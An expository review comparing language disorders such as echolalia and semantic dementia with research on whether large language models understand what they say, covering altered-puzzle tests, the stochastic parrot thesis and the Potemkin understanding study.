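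She could not answer an ordinary question that had no well-known continuation, which is evidence that she was not joking, even though that one exchange read alone would suggest she was. Her completions alone might have been old habits that had survived the damage, but she also learned new songs, so she could clearly still store long sequences of words and reproduce them later. Learning new verbal material is therefore not proof of understanding either.

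An examination of her brain after her death showed that most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, had degenerated on both sides, but the classical speech areas had survived. These were Wernicke's area, which helps recognize the sounds of words; Broca's area, which helps organize speech; and the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibers that connects the two. Together they form a route from hearing a phrase to saying it. Geschwind and his colleagues argued that this route still worked but had lost its connections to the rest of the cortex, on which knowledge of the world and reasons for speaking depend. They called the condition isolation of the speech area. In the traditional classification, it usually counts as mixed transcortical aphasia.

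Harry Whitaker notes that the woman also had damage deep in the brain, including the thalamus, part of which seems to help with finding words. The isolation may therefore not have been the only cause of her loss of comprehension.

Other patients show a similar pattern. *Prominent Echolalia From Isolation of the Speech Area* describes a 58-year-old man who, after a stroke, could not follow simple commands or name objects but unpredictably repeated the examiner's comments. *Language as a Threat* describes Mrs. A, a retired professor of mathematics with almost no comprehension of speech, who echoed speech automatically and sang the words and melodies of well-known songs very well.

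Looking back on the case, Geschwind (1974) wrote that language comprehension is not a single ability, a more careful conclusion than that the woman understood nothing. To finish a phrase, she had to recognize it, which is more than hearing a noise. He compared her with patients who fail when asked to move one arm or leg but respond well to "stand up" or "sit down". A comprehension test would need both kinds of command to detect both their deficit and what they can still do.

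### The right hemisphere's part

Geschwind attributed repetition to the surviving speech areas on the left side of the brain. Berthier, Torres-Prioris and López-Barroso (2017), in *Thinking on Treating Echolalia in Aphasia*, review evidence that the right side often does some or all of the repeating. The most direct evidence comes from a Wada test, in which a doctor briefly shuts down one half of the brain by injecting a sedative into the artery that supplies it. In a patient with damage on the left, an injection on the right stopped the automatic echoing. Other patients with extensive damage to the left speech areas began to echo years after their strokes, when those areas could hardly have been responsible.

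In *Aphasia with anatomical isolation of the language area*, Torres-Prioris, López-Barroso and colleagues scanned two stroke patients whose damage surrounded the left speech areas in the pattern Geschwind described. Parts of these supposedly healthy areas had low metabolic activity, and the fibers connecting them were badly damaged. When one patient repeated words in a scanner, activity increased on the right side of the brain. They concluded that both hemispheres contribute to repetition.

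The scans are weaker evidence than the injection, because a brain area can be active during a task that does not depend on it, as S.A. and P.R.'s judgments of pictures showed. The injection did interfere with the echoing, but this was seen in only one patient. It is also unclear how far any of this applies to the woman of 1968, who had damage on both sides of the brain. Neither account explains why, as Berthier and colleagues note, only a small proportion of people with extensive damage on the left and severe aphasia develop echolalia. The two accounts disagree about where repetition happens, but both accept that a person can repeat accurately while understanding very little.

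### Grammar corrected, falsehoods repeated

Researchers tested whether patients with echolalia only copy sounds by asking them to repeat sentences that contained mistakes. In *A Case of the Isolation of the Language Function* (1976), Haiganoosh Whitaker described a woman with dementia who echoed almost everything said to her. She tended to correct small grammatical errors as she repeated a sentence, so one like "There are two book on the table" would become "There are two books on the table". She didn't change sentences that were grammatical but made no sense, so she would repeat one like "The table is reading two books" exactly as she heard it.

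*Repetition in the Transcortical Aphasias* (Davis et al., 1978) reports a similar split. The patients repeated factually false sentences unchanged but corrected minor errors of grammar, apparently without noticing the change. They were doing more than copying sounds, since some knowledge of grammar operated on the sentence between hearing and speaking.

Not everyone who repeats well makes such corrections. Coslett, Roeltgen and colleagues (1987), in *Transcortical sensory aphasia*, tested four people with fluent but empty speech, poor comprehension and good repetition. The researchers examined their conversation and reading, and whether they recognized and corrected grammatical errors. They concluded that people can repeat a sentence either by using their store of known words or by turning its sounds directly into speech. Some of the patients seemed able to do both, and others only the second.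 This would explain the difference in corrections, because a patient who relies on sounds alone has no reason to change "two book". The study divided only four patients into two subtypes, so the distinction is more a hypothesis than an established classification.

The patients also repeated false sentences faithfully, but this is weak evidence that they did not understand them. A healthy person asked to repeat "Bananas are blue" will do so too, because that is the task. The evidence that these patients did not understand comes from separate comprehension tests. The repetition experiments show that the patients still corrected grammatical errors when their comprehension was poor.

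Correcting a sentence's grammar does not show that a person or a language model has understood it. A model that changes "two book" to "two books" has shown what Mahowald and colleagues call formal competence, which it can have without knowing whether there are any books on the table. The repetition items in some test batteries for models show even less, since copying text does not require grammar.

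Some echoes are harder to classify. Berthier and colleagues cite a bilingual patient who, when an examiner asked "What time is it?", replied "Quelle heure est-il?", translating the question without answering it. Copying sounds would not produce this reply, but a stored link between two very common phrases might. It would be useful to know whether the patient could also translate an entirely new question.

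### What autistic children do with echoes

For a long time, most researchers took an autistic child's echolalia as a sign that the child had not understood, much as Geschwind's readers did with his patient. Many therapists tried to stop it. Estimates of how many autistic children echo range from 25% to 91%, partly because studies define an echo differently.

For *The Functions of Immediate Echolalia in Autistic Children* (1981), Barry Prizant and Judith Duchan videotaped four autistic children in everyday activities and analyzed 1,009 echoes that came straight after another person's words. For each echo, they noted what the child was looking at, what gestures he made, how quickly he replied and what he did next. These details can distinguish echoes that would look identical in a written transcript. A child who echoes "Want some juice?" while looking at the carton and reaching for it is probably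 asking for juice. If he says the same words while looking out of the window and doesn't react when the carton goes back in the refrigerator, he is probably only taking his turn in the conversation.

The analysis produced seven functions, which Prizant (1983), in *Language Acquisition and Communicative Behavior in Autism*, summarizes.

| Function | What the child does with the echo |
|---|---|
| Turn-taking | Fills a turn in a back-and-forth exchange |
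| Declarative | Labels an object, action or place, with a gesture that points it out |
| Yes answer | Agrees with what the other person has just said |
| Request | Asks for an object or an action, usually with the wording slightly changed |
| Nonfocused | Has no apparent purpose, and is often frightened, in pain or otherwise agitated |
| Rehearsal | Repeats the words to help take them in, then says or does something that shows understanding |
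| Self-regulatory | Guides his own movements, speaking in time with them |

The echoes differed in how much comprehension went with them. An echo counts as rehearsal only if evidence of understanding follows. Echoing to take a turn requires very little comprehension, and young children without autism do it too. *Gestalt Language and Gestalt Processing in Autism* reports an experiment in which Boskey and Nelson asked 18 such children, with an average age of 27 months, unanswerable questions. All of them knew that a question calls for a reply, and they tried to take their turn by repeating part of what they had been asked.

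Prizant and Patrick Rydell then analyzed almost 400 delayed echoes (repetitions of something heard much earlier) from three autistic children. They found that the echoes served 14 functions, including protesting and calling for attention. Delayed echoes can puzzle a listener who does not know where they come from. Prizant gives the example of a child who says "Do you want a biscuit?" when he wants one himself. *How do we reconcile the seemingly contradictory theories of Gestalt language processing* describes another autistic child, who used the line "Are you a good witch or a bad witch?" as a greeting. Glinda asks Dorothy this when they first meet in *The Wizard of Oz*, so the line makes sense as a greeting to someone who remembers the scene.

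Prizant concluded that the form of an utterance does not reliably reveal whether the speaker intends to communicate. The evidence for this is good, although it comes from very few children. The evidence for the exact list of functions is weaker, because coders have to infer each purpose from taped behavior, so two coders can agree and both be wrong. Later research with 18 autistic children found that coders could apply the seven categories consistently, but it gave only weak support to the categories themselves. A simple check would be to hand a child milk when he seems to be asking for juice. If he pushes it away and repeats the phrase, the evidence that he is making a request is much stronger.

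A speaker can also mean something by a phrase without understanding each of its words. Prizant allowed that an autistic child might borrow a whole sentence to express a need without fully understanding its structure. Similarly, a traveler using a phrasebook knows what a sentence will get him but may not know which word means "ticket".

### The dispute over gestalt language processing

Prizant proposed that some children who echo speech learn language in a "gestalt" way, from the German for a whole shape. They first memorize long stretches of speech and later break them into parts, while other children start with single words and combine them. He presented this in 1983 as a set of "working arguments" and described a range of styles rather than two kinds of children. In *Echolalia Articles*, on his website, he still maintains that echolalia is probably an alternative route into language for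 many children.

The speech-language pathologist Marge Blanc turned the idea into a therapy program called the Natural Language Acquisition protocol, which divides gestalt development into six stages, with guidance for adults on how to speak to a child at each one. An article by Blanc and colleagues describing the protocol was the most read of 2023 in the journals of the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association. Its central claim about comprehension is that the child takes in a phrase such as "Let's get out of here" as a single unit, without knowing that it consists of words.

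Blanc's main evidence is 15 years of language samples from dozens of autistic and other children at her clinic. Supporters also cite published observations, including a case study of one child, not identified as autistic, whose early speech appeared to contain unanalyzed phrases. Such samples can show that some children say long phrases before they build their own sentences, but they don't directly show what the children understood, which is what the claim is about.

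*A Response to Blanc and Colleagues' Viewpoint on Gestalt Language Processing* (Lorang, Mathée-Scott and colleagues, 2025) makes this its main conceptual objection. It also cites eye-tracking studies that together included over 300 autistic children aged 3 to 17. In some of these studies, children saw a picture of a bike and one of a cookie. On average, they began to look toward the bike when they heard "ride", before the speaker reached the word "bike". A listener who waited for the whole phrase and treated it as one unit could not do that.

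These results are strong evidence of how autistic children usually hear ordinary sentences, but less direct evidence of how a particular child hears a favorite line from a cartoon. A few children could listen differently without changing the average much, and a child who takes most sentences word by word might still store some phrases whole.

Mathée-Scott, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *A novel method for examining autistic children's comprehension of individual words*, tested whether children understood words from the phrases they echoed. They recorded two autistic children, a girl aged 3 and a boy aged 4, picked out phrases that sounded borrowed, and asked the parents to confirm them. The girl's phrases included "Peel banana", from a song. They then showed two related pictures side by side and said things like "Find the banana". The banana appeared with an orange, and the boy, whose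 echoes came partly from game shows, had to tell Alex Trebek from Ken Jennings, both hosts of *Jeopardy!* The parent wore opaque sunglasses to avoid giving away the answer by looking at it.

A child who didn't know the words would look at each picture about half the time. The girl looked at the correct one 68% to 74% of the time, depending on how the researchers phrased the instruction, and the boy 67% to 86%. The girl had scored 50 for understanding speech on a standard test, where the average is 100 and scores below 70 are rare. That score gave little reason to expect the knowledge she showed in the eye-tracking task, which required only that she look at a screen.

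The study was a pilot with two children and 36 short trials each. It also leaves the central claim partly open, because knowing the word "banana" does not prove that the girl was aware of it as a separate word when she said "Peel banana". She could have learned it elsewhere, such as at breakfast. One could test this by giving her an orange and seeing whether she changes the phrase to "Peel orange".

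The critics currently have the better case, mainly because nobody has tested the protocol's specific recommendations. For some stages, the protocol advises adults to leave verbs out of their speech, although Lorang and colleagues cite research in which autistic children learned more language when their parents used more verbs. A systematic search for studies of whether the therapy works found none. Without such studies, there is little basis for speaking to a child in an unusual way, though their absence doesn't show that the therapy fails. The two sides agree on the value of echoes as communication.

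### Familiar puzzles with a changed answer

The first stage of training rewards a language model for doing something very much like finishing "Ask me no questions." The model has seen the phrase many times, and the next words are highly predictable. One way to test whether a model is doing more than this is to change a familiar text so that its well-known continuation is wrong. The altered riddle about the surgeon was an early example.

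When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", most healthy people say two, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. People who understand a question can still answer the familiar version of it by mistake, so a model's failure on an altered puzzle does not prove that it understands nothing.

In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), Kai Yan and colleagues paired simple, well-known arithmetic and reasoning problems with versions that differed by a phrase that changed the answer. For example, a snail that climbs three feet up a ten-foot wall each day and slips back two feet each night reaches the top on the eighth day. If the wall is only three feet high, the snail gets there on the first day. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, then among the strongest reasoning models, lost as much as 60% of their performance on the changed versions.

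A drop like this could occur simply because any change to a familiar text makes it harder. Kaixuan Huang and colleagues addressed this in *MATH-Perturb* (2025) by changing 279 competition problems in two ways. The simple version changed the numbers or wording but could still be solved by the usual method, while a similarly small change in the hard version made that method fail. Scores fell substantially on the hard version, by 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini, and the researchers found models applying the old method without checking whether it still worked. But a problem that needs a new method may be more difficult in itself, so part of the drop probably has nothing to do with familiarity.

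Ciphers allow a cleaner comparison. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reported in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The likely sentences were no easier to decode by the rules, so the model must have been guessing some of the words. In 2024 the same group tested o1, which scored 92% and 47%. Both scores were much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them had not closed.

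The same thing happens with pictures. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), by An Vo and colleagues, reports tests in which models were asked to count the legs of a dog with five legs or the stripes on an Adidas-like logo with four stripes. Leading models of early 2025 answered correctly about 17% of the time. About three-quarters of the wrong answers were the usual number for that object, which points to recall, because misperception would produce errors in both directions.

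Another explanation is that the model notices the change and takes it for a mistake. Someone emailed the snail puzzle with a three-foot wall may reasonably suspect a typo and answer the puzzle he knows. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang et al., 2025) examines reasoning models that override what they have been told, and one pattern it describes is a model deciding that the question must contain an error. This resembles the patients' silent correction of "two book", except that the model's correction changes the meaning. A tester can reduce the ambiguity by stating that the wording is deliberate. If the model then answers correctly, it could follow the altered puzzle all along and had misjudged what the questioner wanted.

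This objection does not apply to a question that spread online in early 2026, because nothing in it looks like a mistake. The speaker wants to wash his car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether he should walk or drive. Advice about short distances nearly always favors walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. In February, the software company Opper put the question to 53 models. Eleven answered "drive" on the first attempt, and only five, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, did so ten times out of ten. Of about 10,000 people who answered the same question, roughly seven in ten chose to drive. The best models were therefore more reliable than the average respondent, but most of the others were far less reliable.

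A single question is weak evidence, however many times it is asked. Once it becomes famous, it also stops being a useful test, because discussions of it enter the training text and "drive" becomes the familiar answer. The same is true of the question about the surgeon who is the boy's father. Models have improved a great deal since the tests of 2024 and early 2025, so those scores are little guide to current systems. But a newer model may succeed on a published variant either because it reads the question more carefully or because it saw the variant in training, and only new variants can distinguish the two.

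### The stochastic parrot thesis

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave this debate its best-known phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Much of the paper concerns problems with ever larger models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from the web. Bender and her colleagues also argue that a language model produces text by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". In their view, the model has no intention to communicate and no model of the world, and its text seems coherent because human readers cannot help looking for a meaning behind words.

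The woman with the isolated speech areas is the best human evidence that fluent conversation is possible without understanding. She produced apt, well-formed replies from stored sequences, and listeners who knew nothing else about her could have read wit into them. The patients who corrected grammar show that people with poor comprehension can even make some repairs that look intelligent. Anyone who argues that a model must understand because its sentences are fluent and fit the conversation has to explain why the same argument would not apply to her.

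The autistic children also borrowed their words, often exactly, yet many of their echoes were requests, answers or protests. So the fact that a model's phrases come from its training text doesn't show that it uses them without understanding. In both human cases, researchers learned what the speaker understood from evidence other than the words, namely the woman's failure to respond to questions and the children's gaze, gestures and later actions.

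The thesis also combines two claims that have held up differently since 2021. "Haphazardly stitching" was a fair description of much of what models wrote then, but it doesn't fit systems that now prove new theorems. The claim about meaning is harder to test, partly because it depends on what meaning is. If a model can keep track of which box holds the ring after a series of swaps, it is using the words to follow a described situation, which is at least one part of a world model. Bender and others who share her view can reply that following a description is different from connecting the word "ring" to actual rings, or from wanting to tell anyone about them.

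No altered puzzle will settle the question of intention, but the test with the juice and the milk can be adapted. A customer-service model writes that it has canceled an order, and the tester arranges for the cancellation to fail. A model that only produces the usual closing phrase will end the conversation as if the cancellation had worked. One that checks the record, finds the order still active and tries again is using the phrase in a way that depends on what happened. Whether it means what it writes is a philosophical question, but this kind of behavior led Prizant and Duchan to treat a child's borrowed words as a request.

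## Semantic dementia and testing the same concept in several ways

Semantic dementia is a progressive disease that erodes a person's knowledge of what words mean and what things are, while grammar and speech sounds last much longer. Unlike the woman who echoed songs and proverbs and said almost nothing of her own, people with semantic dementia hold conversations in their own words. In *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024) give the example of a patient who is asked "How's your comprehension?" and replies "What's comprehension?" The reply is grammatical and fits the conversation, but it shows that the patient no longer knows the word.

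In *Semantic dementia Brazilian study of nineteen cases*, all 19 patients spoke fluently, with intact grammar and speech sounds, but had trouble understanding words. They could still remember events from their own lives and judge where things were in space, so this was not a general mental decline. According to *Primary Progressive Aphasia Treatment*, a clinical review from 2025, patients can follow the grammar of a sentence until late in the disease. Someone at that stage might understand from "The man killed the lion" that the lion died without knowing what a lion is.

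### The order in which knowledge goes

Patients lose knowledge in a fairly regular order. They lose rare things before common ones. In an example from the clinical paper *Semantic dementia*, a person who still knows what a book is may no longer know what an accordion is. Patients also lose atypical members of a category before typical ones. Rare things are often atypical too, but a penguin is a familiar animal and a very unusual bird. Patients also lose specific knowledge before general knowledge, so they come to recognize a robin only as a bird, and later only as an animal.

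Anand and colleagues cite a patient who named the same pictures four times over a year and a half. The patient called the elephant "elephant", then "horse" twice, and finally "animal", and called the chicken "chicken" twice, then "bird", then "animal". "Horse" is false, but "bird" and "animal" are true, so a lenient examiner could accept them even though they reveal a loss. *Frontotemporal dementias* describes the same pattern in patients who can name a cat and a horse but call a tiger a cat and a zebra a horse.

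The loss appears in drawings too. Anand and colleagues asked 19 patients to draw animals after hearing only their names, and asked some of the patients to draw objects the same way. The patients did not have to speak and had no picture to copy. One patient first drew a duck with a beak and two legs, but a year later drew one with four legs and a squarish body. Another drew an airplane with four wings that looked just like the legs on their drawing of a tiger.

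A drawing of a duck with four legs is partly right. The patient still knew that a duck was an animal and had filled in the rest from what most familiar animals look like. Only three patients made drawings at three different times, and judging a drawing is partly subjective. But this patient had drawn a better duck before, so a lifelong lack of skill cannot explain the extra legs.

### The hub account and its simulations

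The most influential explanation places a "hub" for knowledge in the front (anterior) parts of the temporal lobes, which waste away on both sides in this disease. Lambon Ralph (2014), in *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown*, compares the hub to a recipe. The brain stores an elephant's shape, color, sound and name in different areas, but these ingredients make a concept only when the hub combines them. Similar things have similar patterns of activity in the hub. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* describes a tomato's pattern as more like an apple's than a robin's, and least like a hammer's. If damage blurs these patterns, the patient will confuse a tomato with an apple long before confusing it with a hammer. Because the hub serves all the senses, the confusion will affect words, pictures, sounds and the use of objects.

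Timothy Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues tested this idea with a small neural network in 2004. They gave the network one kind of information about a thing, such as an elephant's outline, and trained it to produce the rest, including its name and color. All the information had to pass through one shared layer of units. When they damaged that layer, the network reproduced the main features of semantic dementia, and at every level of damage it did worst on specific knowledge. This happened because telling one bird from another required a more precise pattern than telling a bird from a vehicle, not because the network stored specific facts separately.

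A newer simulation suggests that damage alone may not be enough to produce the pattern of loss seen in semantic dementia. *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* (Jarvis, Klar and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler network trained to list the features of objects arranged in a hierarchy. The researchers then deleted units from its middle layer in stages. With deletion alone, the network lost general and specific features together. When they retrained it after each deletion, it kept the general features and lost the specific ones. If they showed it some objects more often during retraining, it began to mistake the rarer objects for the common ones.

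Jarvis and colleagues suggest that the brain's constant relearning causes the order of loss in patients. Their network lacked the thresholds that the 2004 network applied to its answers, which may be why only theirs needed retraining. Both simulations show that a single system can lose knowledge in this order without a separate part for each kind of fact, but neither can show which process occurs in a brain.

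Snowden, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia*, doubt that the hub exists. They studied 32 people with semantic dementia and found that wasting at the tip of the left temporal lobe was associated with poor naming, while poor word comprehension was more closely associated with wasting farther back. They argue that knowledge depends on connections across a wide network. The dispute is partly about location, since Lambon Ralph also places the center of the hub behind the tip. The order in which patients lose knowledge is well established whichever side is right.

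### The Cambridge Semantic Battery

Someone who cannot name a picture of a camel may have lost the word, the ability to say it, the ability to recognize the picture, or the knowledge of what a camel is. The Cambridge Semantic Battery, which Adlam, Patterson and colleagues (2010) updated in *The Cambridge Semantic Test Battery*, separates these possibilities by using the same 64 items in several tests. The cutoffs in the table come from Lanzoni, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion and location cues bias conceptual retrieval*, and are two standard deviations below the average of ten healthy people.

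| Task | What the patient does | Expected score from guessing, out of 64 | Healthy cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture naming | Sees a camel and says its name | close to 0 | 59.1 |
| Word-picture matching | Hears "camel" and finds it among ten related pictures | 6.4 | 62.7 |
| Camel and Cactus test, pictures | Sees a camel and picks the one of four pictures that goes with it | 16 | 52.7 |
| Camel and Cactus test, words | Does the same with written and spoken words | 16 | 56.6 |

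The Camel and Cactus test is named after two of its items, which go together because both are found in the desert. Choosing the cactus requires some knowledge of where camels live, which the patient can show by pointing.

Each task depends on a different set of skills. Only naming requires speech. The picture version of the Camel and Cactus test requires no words, and the word version requires no recognition of pictures. A patient who fails only at naming probably has trouble finding or saying the word. One who fails whenever words are involved but passes with pictures probably has a problem with language, and one who fails with pictures but passes with words probably has trouble recognizing what he sees. For a patient who fails on the camel in all four tasks, the simplest explanation is that he has lost much of what he knew about camels, because that knowledge is the only thing specific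 to camels that all four tasks require.

Poor attention or a misunderstanding of the instructions could also cause failures in all four tasks, but these problems should affect performance on common things, such as a horse, as much as on rare ones, such as a camel. If the patient passes on common things and fails on rare ones under the same instructions, neither explanation is likely. Examiners also give tests of reasoning and spatial ability, which people with semantic dementia usually pass until late in the disease.

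A patient who knows nothing about camels and guesses in the three pointing tasks will fail all three only about half the time (0.9 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.51). One correct answer therefore does not prove that he still knows what a camel is, and the examiner has to look for consistency over many items.

Snowden and colleagues made such a comparison with another test, in which patients named 40 pictures and later matched the same 40 words to pictures. People with semantic dementia named 16 of the pictures on average and matched about 32 of the words. Seven patients named a picture correctly and then chose the wrong picture for the word, but this happened only nine times in total. Matching was easier, which explains part of this pattern, but if the failures had been random lapses, there should have been more such cases.

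The same person can score very differently on naming and matching. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* (Rogers, Patterson and colleagues, 2015) lists the scores of 15 people with semantic dementia on the Cambridge tasks. One man matched 58 of the 64 words to the right picture but named only 10 of the pictures. His matching score alone would suggest a mild problem, while his naming score alone would suggest an almost total loss. Choosing among ten pictures takes less precise knowledge than producing a name without options, so he may have had partial knowledge of most of the items. A woman at a later stage matched 11 and named 2, and her matching score was not far above chance.

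### Separating familiarity, typicality and specificity

The Cambridge battery can show that a patient has lost knowledge, but it was not built to separate the effects of familiarity, typicality and specificity. Rogers and colleagues designed an 86-item battery to do this, called LOFTS (levels of familiarity, typicality and specificity). One part contains 16 sets of three things that are equally familiar but differ in how typical they are of their category. The other contains 22 pairs of the same kind of thing, one more familiar than the other, such as cheddar and brie, or a lion and a panther. The researchers gave the battery to 15 people with semantic dementia, 10 with semantic aphasia (difficulty using knowledge in the way a task requires, caused by a stroke) and 12 healthy people, though not everyone completed every task.

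| Task | Were familiar things easier in semantic dementia? | Were typical things easier? | Were general distinctions easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting pictures into categories | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matching words to pictures | Yes | Only when the wrong pictures were unlike the right one | Yes |
| Listing members of a category in one minute | Not tested | Not tested | Yes |

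In the naming task, if a patient called a robin a "bird", the examiner asked whether they knew what kind it was. Patients with semantic dementia named typical things better than atypical ones, but healthy people did the reverse, so the patients' difficulty was more than an exaggerated version of the normal one. Typicality did not reliably affect naming in the group with semantic aphasia. Naming was too hard for the most severely impaired patients, so the statistical comparison of typical and atypical things used only the five patients with milder semantic dementia who completed the task.

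In the sorting task, participants first divided the pictures into animals, plants and manufactured objects. In a later session they sorted the animals into land, water and air creatures, and divided the plants and objects in similar ways. Familiarity did not affect sorting, although it had a large effect on naming. A panther is less familiar than a lion, but a patient does not have to tell the two apart to know that both live on land. Typicality did affect sorting, especially into the finer categories.

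Rogers and colleagues varied the wrong pictures in the matching task. The word "cheetah" appeared once with pictures of other cats, once with other mammals, once with other kinds of animals, and once with things that were not animals. Patients did better the less the wrong pictures resembled the right one. When the wrong pictures are not animals, a patient needs to know only that a cheetah is an animal, so a high score is weak evidence that he knows what sort of animal it is.

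In the last task, participants had a minute to list animals or vehicles, and another minute to list a narrower category, birds or boats. Patients with semantic dementia did worse than healthy people on the narrower categories. About 5% of the patients' answers were wrong, compared with 3% for healthy people. Checking only the accuracy of their answers would have revealed almost nothing wrong, because the deficit was in how few answers they gave.

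Rogers and colleagues consider their results consistent with the hub account, but acknowledge that it predicts the direction of these effects but not their size. The results are more directly useful to test designers, because they show that the choice of items and foils can make a patient's knowledge look nearly intact or badly damaged.

After removing ambiguous animals, such as penguins and frogs, Rogers and colleagues found that patients with semantic dementia sorted 91% of the typical and moderately typical things correctly, but only 64% of the atypical ones. Healthy people sorted 98% of the atypical ones correctly. The table applies the patients' two rates to three imaginary tests of 100 pictures.

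| Pictures in the test | Correct on more typical pictures | Correct on atypical pictures | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 more typical, 10 atypical | 82 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 88% |
| 50 more typical, 50 atypical | 46 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 78% |
| 10 more typical, 90 atypical | 9 of 10 | 58 of 90 | 67% |

The patients know the same amount in every row. In the first test, their deficit of 34 percentage points on atypical things lowers the total by only about 3 points. Even the 64% score overstates what they know, because someone who guesses among three categories is right a third of the time. If the patients guessed whenever they did not know, they knew the right category for only about 46% of the atypical things. An average over mostly typical items would not show that they had lost about half of this knowledge.

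### Models that define a concept and then misuse it

Someone who can explain what a haiku is can usually also recognize one and write one, so a teacher can test a person's understanding with only a few questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, examined whether a few questions are also enough to test a language model. The title refers to Potemkin villages, fake settlements that were little more than façades.

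Mancoridis and colleagues say the shortcut works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku's three lines have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, and a question or two will expose it. They use the term "keystone" for a smallest set of questions that exposes every human misunderstanding of a concept. An interpretation *f* labels every possible example or definition of the concept as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. If a person's *f* agrees with *f*\* on the keystone, it must agree with *f*\* everywhere. A model has Potemkin understanding if its *f* agrees with *f*\* on the keystone but differs somewhere else.

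If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, passing a human exam is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. Clinical test batteries have the same limit. Their foils are wrong answers based on the errors patients make, so a system that makes different errors could avoid every foil and still misunderstand the concept.

The study covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, including analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples, generate new ones that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme,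 and recognized this when asked.

After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as a 55% failure rate because they doubled the error rate so that 100% would correspond to guessing. Results varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the generation tasks and Qwen2-VL failed 62%.

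These errors could come from a concept that is slightly wrong but stable, like the haiku with eight syllables in the middle, or from one that changes from one question to the next. To find out which, the researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether that text was an example. A model with a stable misconception would classify the text the same way both times. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61.

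A third procedure used questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade the answers. It also graded answers that it had deliberately made slightly wrong. Across nine models, the grades were wrong about 31% of the time, which the study doubles and reports as 0.62.

### What the failures can and cannot show

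The study did not measure how often people who define these concepts correctly misapply them. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks were not too hard, and give examples of errors they say a person who understood the concept would not make. But this resembles the assumption, which De Renzi called naive, that healthy people would make no mistakes on a test of mimed actions. A comparison group would be especially useful for the psychological biases, where models had to judge whether real posts from an online forum showed a particular bias. Experts labeled the posts, but thoughtful people, who rarely disagree about whether two words rhyme, may disagree about whether someone's complaint is an example of the sunk cost fallacy.

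The grading procedure has a similar problem. In one of the study's examples, a model is asked how two people are related if one person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answers "third cousins", then rejects that answer when grading it. A person who knows what third cousins are could also lose count of the generations. Mancoridis and colleagues treat every such disagreement as a misunderstanding of the concept, but some are probably slips in applying it. A tendency to approve everything would also raise the rate of disagreement, because half of the answers to be graded were deliberately wrong. Such a model would be like the patient who says yes to every question, and its rate would be weak evidence about its understanding of any concept.

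Another objection is that a single definition is too weak a test of understanding, even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required a model to classify several examples correctly before they gave it credit for the keystone, and then checked whether it could answer ten more questions. The stricter requirement helped only modestly. But ten questions are a demanding standard, since a model that classifies 90% of examples correctly would get ten in a row right only about 35% of the time.

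These reservations don't easily explain the contrast between defining a concept and using it. Definitions of "sonnet" and "Pareto optimality" appear on many web pages in similar words, so a model can produce one much as Geschwind's patient finished a proverb. New examples are harder to find ready-made. The study gives good reason not to accept a definition as proof that a model can use a concept, though it doesn't show that the model has no grasp of the concept.

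The models' failures also differ from those in semantic dementia. A patient who has lost the concept of a camel tends to fail on it in every task, which suggests that the problem is the concept itself. The models passed one task on a concept and failed others, so the cause may lie partly in what each task requires. Rhyming, for example, depends on how words sound, but a model receives words as text tokens, without their sounds. That could explain some failures with poetry, but not those in game theory.

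The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and those that reasoned before answering had mixed results. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 for inconsistency and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, far better than GPT-4o. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did not reason first, scored 0.09, so a model could be consistent without reasoning. Reasoning also did not reliably help models apply a concept. DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, while DeepSeek-V3, which is from the same company but answers directly, failed 36%. Models have since become far more capable, so these rates should not be applied to current ones. Current models may well pass most of the original items, and a new test would need fresh examples and a group of people doing the same tasks.

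### Rare and atypical items in tests of models

For a language model, familiarity depends largely on how often something appears in its training text. The training program can adjust the weights each time it appears, so a model should know more about lions than about a little-known beetle. o1 showed a related effect on the ciphers described earlier, decoding them far more reliably when the answer was a likely sentence. But those results are from 2024 and concern the probability of whole sentences, not knowledge of rare things.

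The error of the models that counted four legs on a five-legged dog is closer to a typicality effect. Like the patient who drew a duck with four legs, they replaced an unusual feature with the typical one, but probably for a different reason. The patient had lost what made a duck different from other animals, whereas the models' information about normal dogs was intact and seems to have outweighed what the picture showed.

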